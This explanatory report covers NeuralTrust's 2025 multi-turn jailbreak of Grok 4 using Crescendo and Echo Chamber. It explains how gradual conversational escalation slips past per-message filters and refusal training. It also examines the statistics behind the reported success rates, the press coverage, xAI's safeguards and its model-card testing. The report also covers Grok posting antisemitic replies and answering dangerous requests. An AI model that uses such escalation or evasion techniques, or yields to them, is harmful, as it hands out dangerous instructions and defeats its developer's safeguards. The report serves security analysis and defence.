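# NeuralTrust's jailbreak of Grok 4 within 48 hours of launch

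## What did NeuralTrust do to Grok 4 in July 2025?

Grok 4 is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to what users type. Elon Musk's company xAI released it on 9 July 2025. Two days later NeuralTrust, a Barcelona firm that sells security products for AI systems, reported that its researchers had got the model to give instructions it should have refused, for making an incendiary device, an illegal drug and a toxin. They did this through conversation alone, combining two techniques that were already public, Crescendo and Echo Chamber.

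### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Security researchers call this a jailbreak, which means using prompts, the messages a user sends to a model, to get it to produce content that its developer meant it to refuse. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), a later academic paper by NeuralTrust staff, uses the phrase "malicious manipulation of prompts and inputs" in its definition. "Malicious" is a little narrow, since researchers also jailbreak models to find weaknesses before somebody else does, a practice known as red-teaming.

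*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the Microsoft paper that described Crescendo, defines a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A model trained on the public internet has learned some chemistry that its developer would rather it did not explain to strangers. Teaching the model to refuse makes it less likely to share that knowledge but does not necessarily remove it. A jailbreak works by weakening the model's tendency to refuse.

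Jailbreaking a model differs from breaking into a computer. An intruder typically exploits a mistake in a program's code or a stolen password to take something that belongs to someone else, such as files or control of the machine, while a jailbreaker obtains text. When Microsoft announced Crescendo on 11 April 2024, it stressed that the attack, which defeated content filtering, posed no direct threat to the privacy of other users or to the security of the AI system itself. The harm therefore depends on the text, which in Microsoft's examples ranges from a chatbot talking like a pirate to detailed instructions for illegal activities.

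Microsoft also distinguishes jailbreaks like NeuralTrust's, where the user is the attacker, from attacks in which a third party hides instructions in a document or email that an innocent user then asks the model to read.

Developers rarely rely on a single defence. xAI (2025) names three layers of defence in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, and they are a fair guide to how such systems generally work.

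The first layer is safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to recognize and decline harmful requests. This training changes the model itself, so it applies wherever the model runs. The second is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Because it is ordinary text, it is easy to change or leave out. The third is a set of filters, which are separate checks, often smaller AI models. An input filter blocks certain requests before the main model answers them, and an output filter inspects the answer before the user gets it.

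xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives the clearest picture of these layers on Grok 4. The card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, so we can't tell from it what was in place on the first day. By then xAI relied heavily on the system prompt. Its refusal policy told Grok 4 to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm to others, including through violent crime, fraud and hacking. xAI found that putting this policy in the system prompt greatly reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered. The input filters covered a shorter list of subjects: biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. A request about a toxin might well trigger a filter, but for one about an incendiary device or an illegal drug, the training and the system prompt would probably be the only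 safeguards.

### The model and the firm

xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), called the new model the most intelligent in the world. Subscribers to xAI's paid plans could use it in an app, and developers could connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Musk presented the model in a livestream a day after an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic content on his social network X, according to CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*.

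In the app, xAI writes the system prompt, and users cannot replace it. Developers using the API can supply their own system prompt or send none. If they send none, the middle layer contains only the instructions xAI adds itself, if any.

NeuralTrust was a small company at the time. MWC Barcelona's *NeuralTrust*, an exhibitor listing for the city's technology fair, gives the company's founding year as 2022 and its stage as "seed", the earliest round of outside investment. The listing names two products, a gateway that checks a customer's AI traffic for attacks and stops them, and an automated red-teaming engine that attacks the customer's own systems to find their weak points. The firm has since grown. It raised $20 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *NeuralTrust raised $20M to police the AI agents companies can’t even count*, and now sells mostly to companies that run AI agents,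 programs that act on their own inside a company's systems.

NeuralTrust was selling a remedy for the weakness it reported in Grok 4. The European Union has helped fund the firm, and the project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, distinguishes NeuralTrust's product from rival tools that "analyze prompts in isolation". Publishing an attack that gets past such tools therefore also promotes NeuralTrust's gateway. This is normal in the security business, where firms make their names by publishing attacks, and it does not make a finding false.

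### Crescendo and Echo Chamber

Both techniques are multi-turn attacks, which spread the jailbreak over several turns, each made up of a message and its reply. Most jailbreaks that circulated earlier were a single message that the user pasted in.

Crescendo, the older of the two, starts with a harmless conversation about a subject and gradually escalates it, building on the model's own replies. Russinovich and colleagues tested it on the leading chatbots of early 2024, including ChatGPT, two of Google's Gemini models, Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's assistant, and reported high success rates on all of them. They also built a tool that automates the attack. Microsoft said that the attack usually takes fewer than ten turns, and that the company had quickly shared its findings with other AI vendors so they could check their own systems.

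Alobaid (2025) published the Echo Chamber attack on NeuralTrust's site more than a year later, on 23 June 2025. The attack uses indirect hints and the model's own earlier answers to make forbidden content look like a natural continuation of the conversation, without the user ever asking for it outright. Three days later NeuralTrust (2025) announced the discovery more widely. Ahmad Alobaid's team had found the method during routine attacks on the firm's own security platform. It worked against models from OpenAI and Google in a black-box setting, where the attacker knows only what any user can learn by typing to the system.

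Echo Chamber and Crescendo are closely related. Alobaid and colleagues describe Echo Chamber as "a gradual escalation method", which would describe Crescendo just as well. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* describes the differences between them as subtle and less important than the fact that an attacker can use them together.

When Grok 4 went on sale, Echo Chamber had been public for sixteen days, hardly enough time for a developer to study it in depth. Crescendo had been public for fifteen months and was an established technique with a research paper, an automated tool and published countermeasures.

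### Why a conversation can hide its purpose

Banks have long dealt with a similar problem. Where the law requires them to report large cash deposits, money launderers split a large sum into small ones. A clerk looking at a single deposit has nothing to report, but the pattern is obvious to someone who reviews a month of the account's activity.

An input filter that checks each message separately can catch one that names a forbidden thing or whose wording reveals a harmful purpose, but a multi-turn attack doesn't need any such message. Microsoft had this problem when it first tried to defend its own products against Crescendo. Its standard filter could not detect the intent because no individual prompt was a threat, and searching for keywords did not help much. The threat became clear only when engineers looked at the messages together.

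It is harder to explain why the model itself doesn't detect where the conversation is heading, since it has the whole conversation available each time it answers. Microsoft's explanation is that each new request goes only a little beyond what the model has already written, so the latest step doesn't look unusual. A refusal policy that depends on *clear* intent, like the one xAI later described, is hard to apply here because no single sentence states the user's intent.

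Microsoft adapted its input filters to read the prior conversation as well as the newest message, and found that this made Crescendo significantly less effective even with the same detectors. It also added a separate AI system, trained on examples of attacks, to watch for harmful exchanges. Another option is to filter the output. Dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever conversation led to them, so an output filter doesn't have to work out what the user wanted. Each of these defences has drawbacks. Many innocent conversations also drift, for example from the history of a war to the weapons used in it, and a defence that treats every such drift as an attack will frustrate many legitimate users, such as students and novelists.

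### The test of 9 to 11 July

NeuralTrust described the test in a post on its website dated 11 July 2025. The page has since changed. The current version, *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025), has a revision date of October 2026, while press reports from July 2025 quote the original and credit it to Alobaid. According to the current version, the researchers worked by hand between 9 and 11 July, sending messages to the live model through xAI's API with no system prompt. They restarted the session repeatedly so that attempts would begin from a clean state, and they counted an attempt as a success when the model produced step-by-step harmful output that matched the goal they had set.

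NeuralTrust first tried to get Grok 4 to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, a simple incendiary device. NeuralTrust took this goal from the Crescendo paper, where Microsoft's researchers had used it as one of their test cases.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* reports that the researchers' first attempts were too direct and triggered Grok 4's safeguards. The model therefore had working defences against an approach it could detect, even without a system prompt. The researchers then used Echo Chamber, which brought the model closer to giving the forbidden instructions but was not enough by itself for this first goal. They added Crescendo, and the model produced the instructions after two more turns.

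Grok 4 refused at first, but complied when NeuralTrust's researchers combined two methods within two days of its release. The researchers needed no privileged access. They used the interface that xAI was selling to developers, and nothing in their account involves xAI's servers or other customers' data.

The team then tried two more goals, which it also chose by hand from the Crescendo paper. One was methamphetamine production, and the other was a toxin, a category that SecurityWeek describes as covering toxic substances or chemical weapons. NeuralTrust reported that 67% of attack attempts produced the forbidden content for the incendiary device, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for the toxin, though the reliability of these percentages depends on the number of attempts. In one attempt, the model gave the harmful answer in a single turn, before the researchers had used Crescendo.

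In NeuralTrust's original post, which CSO Online's *New Grok-4 AI breached within 48 hours using ‘whispered’ jailbreaks* quotes, Alobaid wrote that such attacks get past filters based on keywords or intent because they exploit the wider conversation. He urged developers to test their models' defences over many turns as well as on single messages.

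## How strong was the evidence, and did the press report it accurately?

One success is enough to show that somebody can jailbreak a model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on how to read success rates, calls this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". NeuralTrust's test was decent evidence of that kind, because the firm named its techniques and targets, and anyone who doubted the result could buy access to the same model.

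The percentages, which are meant to show how often the attack works, are much weaker evidence. To judge them, a reader needs to know how many times the researchers tried the attack, what they counted as a try, and who decided whether a try had succeeded.

### The missing number of attempts

NeuralTrust's post on Grok 4 doesn't give the number of attempts, and neither do the press reports that quoted the original in July 2025. As far as anyone can tell, the firm never published it. This is odd, because less than three weeks earlier it had published one for a similar test. In June, Alobaid reported 200 attempts per model for Echo Chamber, a number that SecurityWeek repeated in its article on that attack. (That number has its own problem. The June post describes eight categories of content, two variants of the attack and ten attempts with each, which makes 160.)

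The smallest counts that produce the Grok 4 figures are 2 successes in 3 attempts for the incendiary device, 1 in 2 for methamphetamine and 3 in 10 for the toxin. All three percentages could therefore come from as few as fifteen conversations, though they could also come from several hundred. Such simple fractions are only weak evidence that the samples were small.

Statisticians use intervals to show how much the sample size matters. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed result. For a share p of successes in n attempts, the two ends of the 95% interval are

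(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If, hypothetically, the 67% came from 2 successes in 3 attempts, the interval would run from about 21% to 94%, so the attack could usually fail or nearly always work. If it came from 20 successes in 30 attempts, the interval would be about 49% to 81%, and we could say with some confidence that the attack worked roughly half the time or more.

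The comparison between topics has the same weakness. The falling success rates don't establish that Grok 4 guarded the more dangerous knowledge better, because NeuralTrust's readers can't tell how many attempts each rate is based on. If the toxin figure comes from 3 successes in 10 attempts, its interval is about 11% to 60%, which overlaps heavily with 21% to 94%. If it comes from 9 in 30, the interval is about 17% to 48%, just below the interval for 20 in 30, and the difference is probably real.

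A bigger sample would reduce the role of luck, but NeuralTrust picked its three topics by hand, so even a thousand attempts on each would not give a success rate for harmful requests in general.

### Retries and judges

An attacker can usually try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The 30% toxin figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a 30% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, over four attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance will be higher than this if the attacker learns from each refusal and lower if they repeat a wording that never works.

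A weak attack can also look strong if researchers try it many times and count the best result. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by putting 160 questions from an earlier jailbreak study to a small version of Meta's Llama 2, without using a jailbreak. The earlier study had recorded a 31% success rate with one try per question. With fifty tries per question and a setting that made replies more random, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83%. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in the earlier study had stayed below 60% on Llama 2.

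This matters especially for multi-turn attacks, because the attacker can try again after a refusal. NeuralTrust's own researchers, Alobaid and colleagues, acknowledge the criticism, citing an argument by Yang and others that the success of some multi-turn attacks may simply reflect repeated sampling. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under the same limits on turns and retries, and found that some lost much of their advantage. They concluded that success rates partly measure "how much search the attacker was allowed to perform".

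Repeated attempts probably don't explain all of NeuralTrust's result, though. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages with conversations at one attempt each, and the conversations still exposed more weaknesses. NeuralTrust didn't report how often either technique alone, or a plain request repeated the same number of times, worked on Grok 4. Without those baselines, we can't tell how much of its result came from the conversation and how much from trying again.

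NeuralTrust judged the replies itself, and even a fairly accurate judge can distort a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, both with a true success rate of 50%. The judge's verdicts average 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. In his June post, Alobaid conceded that some outputs were ambiguous or incomplete and had led to occasional false positives.

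Most people can recognize instructions for a petrol bomb, but judging instructions for a toxin takes a chemist, and NeuralTrust doesn't mention one. A confident recipe that would never work could therefore have counted as a success. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the safeguards of leading models, Davies distinguishes a one-off bad answer from what he calls a universal jailbreak, which consistently gets harmful and *accurate* information out of a model. NeuralTrust's results don't show that it had a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a more useful measure, an estimate of what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models tested under identical conditions.

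### NeuralTrust's later paper

The firm tested Grok 4 again in an academic paper dated November 2025 and posted in January 2026. Alobaid and colleagues tested five models by hand on three tasks, with at most four attempts per task. The tasks were a racist manifesto, an article arguing that all vaccines are unsafe, and the same incendiary device as before. Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the forbidden content for all three tasks, and GPT-4.1 did so for all but the incendiary device.

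This is the closest thing to a replication of the July result, although the same firm carried it out. In the paper, Echo Chamber was enough by itself to achieve the first goal, which it had not been in July. The researchers also believed that the services hosting the models added their own safety instructions. If that was true of Grok 4, the jailbreak did not depend on an empty system prompt.

The rules favored the attacker, however. When a model refused, the researchers often edited the question and resubmitted it, so what counted as four attempts could include more than four tries. A model that complies 30% of the time would probably fail such a test. The paper's results therefore support the claim that the attack works on Grok 4 but don't help estimate how often it works.

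The paper's percentages come from a separate, automated comparison on twelve tasks. Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of cases, Crescendo in 28.6%, and DAN, a well-known single-message jailbreak, in 9.5%. All the models had refused when asked directly, so this test had a baseline that the July one lacked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the attacks and scored the results, with a second automated check and some human review. Which of the two multi-turn attacks did better depended on the subject. Echo Chamber led by 55.0% to 19.0% on violence, while Crescendo led by 66.7% to 50.0% on fraud and manipulation.

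None of these percentages applies to Grok 4. The automated comparison covered seven models from OpenAI and Google and left xAI's out.

### How the post changed

The July 2025 press reports confirm the three percentages and the general course of the test. Only the current version by Pignati mentions the use of the live API, the absence of a system prompt, the restarted sessions and the definition of success. It is also the only source for the statement that the researchers ran the tests by hand, since the 2025 coverage mentions only that they chose the topics by hand.

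The system prompt matters most here because if NeuralTrust sent none, it attacked a Grok 4 that lacked one of its main safeguards. Pignati's claim that it sent none is plausible, but it appears in the same sentence as a citation of tests that another security firm, SplxAI, ran on Grok 4 without a system prompt. Whoever revised the post may have mistakenly applied that condition to NeuralTrust's test.

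At least one claim is stronger in the current version of the post than in the original. According to the original, as quoted by SecurityWeek, the final push with Crescendo "typically succeeds within two iterations", after which the model either complies or refuses. According to the current version, it succeeded within two turns "in every case" where Echo Chamber had gained a foothold.

Other numbers in the current version suggest careless editing. Pignati writes that multi-turn attacks succeed in 92.78% of "enterprise test environments" and credits NeuralTrust's own data from 2026. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) had already reported exactly that figure as the technology company Cisco's result for a single model, Mistral Large-2. Attacks succeeded less often against the other seven models in the study, with a rate of 25.86% for one of them. The post also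 credits a 73% figure for vulnerable deployments to NeuralTrust in one place and to the research firm Gartner in another.

Missing or unreliable details about a test's settings can matter a great deal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models, including a later and different xAI model, Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on that model's reasoning mode went with a drop of 44.83 percentage points in the success rate, with everything else in the test unchanged. (Cisco sells AI security too, but it published its sample sizes.)

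NeuralTrust's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how it presented its result. When the firm announced Echo Chamber in June 2025, its co-founder Alejandro Domingo called single-prompt analysis "obsolete" and promoted the company's new defences in the same statement. Such a firm has good reason to time its announcements for a big launch and not to report failed attacks.

Çelebi (2025), in *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak*, reported that NeuralTrust had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5, the next big launch, within 24 hours of its release on 7 August. NeuralTrust again used Echo Chamber to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The July result was therefore not unique to Grok 4, and it is no basis for ranking xAI's model below its competitors.

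### The press coverage

The security press copied the three percentages correctly, but no outlet reported trying the attack or quoted an expert from outside NeuralTrust. TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* came closest to original reporting, with written comments from Alobaid, the researcher whose work it described. It also said the combined attack was more effective than either technique alone, but gave no figures. Reporters can do a little more even when they can't repeat a test. Axios, for example, reviewed the prompt for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), its story about a later jailbreak by the firm Mindgard.

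SecurityWeek quoted the most of NeuralTrust's original wording and noted that no jailbreak works every time. Infosecurity Magazine was also careful, and mentioned that the researchers had chosen their topics by hand. But neither publication pointed out that a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

The wording became less accurate as outlets repeated the story. Ahmed, in *Researchers Jailbreak Elon Musk's Grok-4 AI Within 48 Hours of Launch*, an article for the news site Hackread, wrote that Grok 4 gave instructions for Molotov cocktails "67% of the time". The figure applies only to NeuralTrust's own tests of its attack, but the phrase makes it sound as if two out of three people who asked would get an answer. SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken* summarized the Hackread article and repeated the phrase. A brief on the site OODA Loop, summarizing SecurityWeek,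 described the toxin test as "toxic weapon creation". "Breached" in CSO Online's headline and "compromised" in Ahmed's article wrongly suggest a break-in.

Press reports also made a factual mistake about the attack. CSO Online described Echo Chamber as working across several conversations, with the attacker opening a new thread and referring back to earlier chats. Ahmed likewise wrote of "multiple conversations", and SC Media of "various conversations". Alobaid and colleagues describe the attack as taking place over several turns of a single conversation. A security manager who relied on the press version might switch off the model's memory of past chats and think the problem solved, when the attack needs only the history of the current chat.

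The story reached general readers through Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, an article about the launch. By 15 July, the magazine had added a sentence saying that "hackers" had found ways to jailbreak Grok 4 and get dangerous information, such as how to make bombs. The magazine didn't name NeuralTrust or anyone else, so the sentence may refer to other jailbreaks and can't count as independent confirmation.

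### The OECD's entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of harm from AI, which uses software to sort news stories into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might occur. Its entry *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* classes NeuralTrust's test as an incident. The entry's summary and its reasoning for the classification are labelled "AI generated", and a disclaimer says they should not be treated as the OECD's official views.

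The entry's reasoning is contradictory. It first describes the harm as "the potential for injury or harm to persons", which would make the event a hazard. The next sentence classifies it as an incident because the jailbreak "demonstrates realized harm" through the model's outputs, but neither sentence describes an actual injury. The entry lists public interest, reputational, and economic or property harm, but not physical injury.

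"Hazard" would have been the better label, because instructions for a weapon injure people only if somebody uses them, and here the people who received them were researchers testing whether the model would refuse. The argument that dangerous text is harmful as soon as a model produces it is reasonable for some outputs, such as a fake sexual image of a real person, which can wrong that person as soon as someone makes it. The following month, in the OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), the monitor's software again treated the generation of instructions as harm.

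Anyone who uses the monitor to count how often AI has hurt people will therefore include a product test. The five articles listed under the Grok 4 entry all cover the same test by the same firm, so they are not independent confirmations.

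## How did xAI respond?

xAI doesn't appear to have said anything in public about NeuralTrust's report. The company "did not immediately respond" when CSO Online asked for comment in July 2025, and no later statement has come to light. Anyone who wants to know what xAI did about the jailbreak has to infer it from what the company said on other subjects and from the changes it made to its models.

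It is also unclear whether NeuralTrust warned xAI before publishing. Alobaid and colleagues wrote in a later academic paper that the affected providers were notified before its release, but this doesn't establish whether xAI was warned in July. Any warning then must have been short, since NeuralTrust began testing on the 9th and published on the 11th. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually give its maker weeks or months to fix it before publishing. That practice suits jailbreaks less well, because a developer can't fix them with a single patch, and both of NeuralTrust's techniques were already public.

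### Other problems in the same week

xAI did respond publicly to other failures that week. After an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X on 8 July, the company apologized "for the horrific behavior many experienced", as Fortune (2025) reported. It also published an analysis of the cause, which the blogger Willison (2025) quoted on 12 July. xAI's engineers had run experiments on the bot's instructions, including ablations, which take out one part at a time to see what changes. They traced the behavior to three lines. One encouraged the bot to offend "politically correct" people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

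xAI concluded that these lines had made the bot go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. This is loosely similar to the weakness NeuralTrust exploited, in that a model continued in the direction a conversation had already taken. But the bot was following a bad instruction and reacting to other people's posts, while Echo Chamber works on the model's own replies and needs no such instruction. Deleting the three lines would not have stopped it.

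On 15 July xAI announced fixes for two faults in Grok 4 (Willison, 2025). When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk or xAI had said. xAI added instructions to the system prompt telling Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity, and posted the new wording on GitHub.

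These problems were more embarrassing than a jailbreak and easier to fix. Ordinary users ran into them without trying, and anyone on X could read the antisemitic posts. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which US lawmakers sent about the posts, asked what safety testing the company had completed before updating Grok. A few lines in the system prompt could correct the surname and opinion faults, but no comparable edit makes a model immune to a jailbreak that builds gradually over a conversation. The prompts xAI posts on GitHub are for its consumer products, so if NeuralTrust used the API without a system prompt, as it states in the current version of its post, its test would not have included the new lines.

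### The July filters

xAI also added some rudimentary filters, which an independent tester noticed on 15 July. The tester had got dangerous answers from Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July, largely by just asking. The filters seemed to look for keywords and to cover chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm. They did not stop any of the methods the tester had used. On 16 July the tester spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and passed on more findings, but saw no further safeguards as a result.

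Nothing public connects these filters to NeuralTrust's report. The subjects they cover match the tester's findings well, but include only one of NeuralTrust's three goals, the toxin. A keyword filter would also be an odd response to NeuralTrust's report, whose main point was that the attack avoids suspicious words.

### The August model card

By 20 August 2025, the date of the model card, the system prompt contained both the refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. xAI reported that the warning made attacks much less successful because the model could reason about the policy before answering.

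xAI justified its filters for biological and chemical weapons by pointing to how much Grok 4 knew. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the model scored 60% through the API, against 22.1% for human experts. xAI had removed the safeguards for this test, so the score measures what a successful jailbreaker might get access to. With the safeguards in place, the company judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low.

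To test the safeguards, xAI wrote a broad set of requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes and translated them into five other languages, which brought the total to several thousand. A second AI model judged whether Grok 4 had correctly refused each one. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreak text added to the user's message. For the API, it also tested jailbreak text in the system prompt.

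The answer rate was 0.00 without jailbreak text, both in the API and in the app. With jailbreak text in the user's message it was 0.00 in the API and 0.01 in the app, and with jailbreak text in the system prompt it was 0.01. (xAI rounded to two decimals, so 0.00 could still mean up to 14 answers in every 3,000 requests.)

Grok 4's refusal policy worked less well when the model was carrying out tasks than when it was only chatting. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious tasks that take several steps and require software tools, the model's answer rate without any jailbreak was 0.14, or about one task in seven.

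### Why both sets of figures can be true

NeuralTrust reported success rates of 30% to 67%, and six weeks later xAI reported answer rates of at most 1% in chat. These results are compatible because NeuralTrust attacked the model within two days of its launch, while xAI tested it with the August safeguards switched on. xAI published no results for Grok 4 without the refusal policy, so we can't tell how the launch version would have done on the same test.

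The August figures also provide little evidence about how the model handles multi-turn conversations. xAI put its jailbreak text into a single message or the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses the same set of harmful requests and describes them as "single-turn". A model can do very well on such a test and still be jailbroken over several turns. Conley and Chang found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the same models in a different order and exposed different failures.

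xAI's choice of requests matters too. Every one of them showed the clear intent that the refusal policy told Grok 4 to look for, and that a multi-turn attack conceals. The card is decent evidence that by August Grok 4 refused people who openly announced a crime, including many who pasted in a stock jailbreak. It is hardly any evidence about an attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

### Criticism of the card

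About two weeks after the card appeared, a critic who follows AI companies' safety practices published a harsh review of it and of the Risk Management Framework released alongside it. The framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests before deployment, but did not specify whether this limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The critic's main objection was that xAI relied on safeguards to keep Grok 4 safe but reported no red-teaming of them. A low average answer rate on a fixed list of requests gives little assurance if an attacker can find one working jailbreak and reuse it.

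The critic also tried Grok 4 about a week after the date on the card, and it still answered a plain request for instructions for making a nerve agent. A week later it refused, and some words now seemed to trigger an input filter. This is hard to reconcile with the card, in which xAI described filters against chemical weapons as already running. Perhaps xAI was still rolling them out, or they worked much less well on other people's requests than on xAI's own. The critic also noticed that xAI had removed the name of an outside evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, from the card a day or two after publication without changing the date.

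xAI doesn't seem to have replied to this criticism directly. It did replace the framework in December 2025 with the current one, which xAI says complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Some of its later model cards also supply things the critic had found missing.

### Later model cards

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, describes a change that bears directly on NeuralTrust's test. xAI now inserted a safety prompt before every conversation in the API, and a developer's own system prompt came after it. Leaving the system prompt empty therefore no longer removed the refusal policy. This probably helped, but it may not be enough against a multi-turn attack, since Grok 4 also complied in NeuralTrust's later tests, possibly with similar instructions in place.

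The card also lists what the policy prohibited, including weapons, explosives and drugs in Schedule I, the most restricted category in US law. Methamphetamine, the subject of one of NeuralTrust's three goals, is in Schedule II, so on a literal reading the policy did not cover it. In the Grok 4.1 card in November, xAI described the policy more broadly, as refusing requests with a clear intent to break the law.

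In that November card, xAI corrected its earlier ones. It had reported testing in six languages, but while testing Grok 4.1 it discovered that it had run only the English requests. The near-perfect August result was therefore for English alone. With all the languages included, the answer rate was 0.07 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before replying and 0.05 for the version that replies directly. xAI warned that these figures can't be compared directly with the old ones.

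Grok 4.1's answer rates were lower with jailbreak text (0.02 or less) than without it, probably because xAI counted only answers to requests that the model would have refused without the jailbreak.

The same card includes the first published test of xAI's input filter. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those for restricted chemical knowledge. When xAI added text meant to manipulate the filter, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests. Every request in the test was a single message.

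xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, still used single-turn requests and single-turn jailbreaks, with answer rates of 0.02 or less. On AgentHarm the rate had risen to 0.30, about double that of Grok 4. xAI had by now given outside evaluators an early version of the model so they could red-team its refusals, which was one of the things missing in August, but it published neither their names nor their results.

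The April card reports results for the original Grok 4 from an automated auditing tool that xAI built. The tool starts from handwritten scenarios, develops them in detail and pressures the model to misbehave. In the chat scenarios, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse 19% of the time, compared with 33% for Grok 4.1 and 14% for Grok 4.20. The 19% is not a jailbreak success rate, because xAI designed the scenarios to tempt the model and didn't report how many turns they took. But it is far above the 1% in the August card, which came from a fixed list of requests.

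xAI first reported a multi-turn jailbreak test a year after NeuralTrust's post, in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). (SpaceXAI is the name under which xAI now does business.) The card is dated 14 July, six days after the launch reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a much shorter delay than the six weeks for Grok 4. SpaceXAI tried a range of attacks, some in one message and some over several turns, and Grok 4.5 answered 0.73% of the harmful requests. The company gave only this combined figure, so a weakness in long conversations could have disappeared in the average.

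SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, reports a "long-horizon" test that includes Crescendo by name, along with other multi-turn jailbreaks and longer malicious tasks. Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 1.0% of the attacks. Crescendo had been public for 28 months by then. The card doesn't mention Echo Chamber. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, the answer rate rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9% for Grok 4.6.

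The 1.0% figure is the closest xAI has come to publishing a response to NeuralTrust, and if it holds up, it is a big improvement on 30% to 67%. But it has the same gaps as NeuralTrust's figures. SpaceXAI did not report the number of attacks, turns or retries, or whether the attacks were adaptive or followed a fixed script, which would make them much weaker. Retries matter even at this level because, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

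An outside test of Grok 4.5 shows how misleading a low average can be. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's researchers broke the model's safeguards against high-risk misuse for under $300, and those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for a similar sum. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same effort. FAR.AI was looking for an attack that works reliably, while SpaceXAI was averaging over many attacks, most of which fail. Both results can be correct, but FAR.AI's is more relevant to someone worried about a determined attacker.

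SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026 and said in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) that it had the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also claimed record scores on two benchmarks for blocking malicious requests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for cybersecurity. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own internal test, and neither claim is about multi-turn jailbreaks.

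## What did the jailbreak suggest about xAI's testing before release?

The jailbreak by itself suggested very little about xAI's testing before the 9 July 2025 release, since even extensively tested models get jailbroken. Other findings from the same week are more damaging because they involve dangerous answers that Grok 4 gave without a jailbreak.

### The missing model card

xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, so outsiders had no account of how the company had tested the model's safety. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed or would appear. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready, but according to Nolan most leading developers had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models.

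xAI had also promised more than this. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Nolan describes as including a promise to disclose what a model can do and which uses are inappropriate, and to be transparent about risk assessments and their results. Nolan mentions no deadline, so it is debatable whether publishing a card six weeks late broke the promise. On launch day, though, xAI had published nothing about the risks it had assessed in Grok 4.

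California has since made this kind of disclosure legally required. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report before or when they release a new model. The largest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The act took effect in January 2026, so it did not cover Grok 4's launch.

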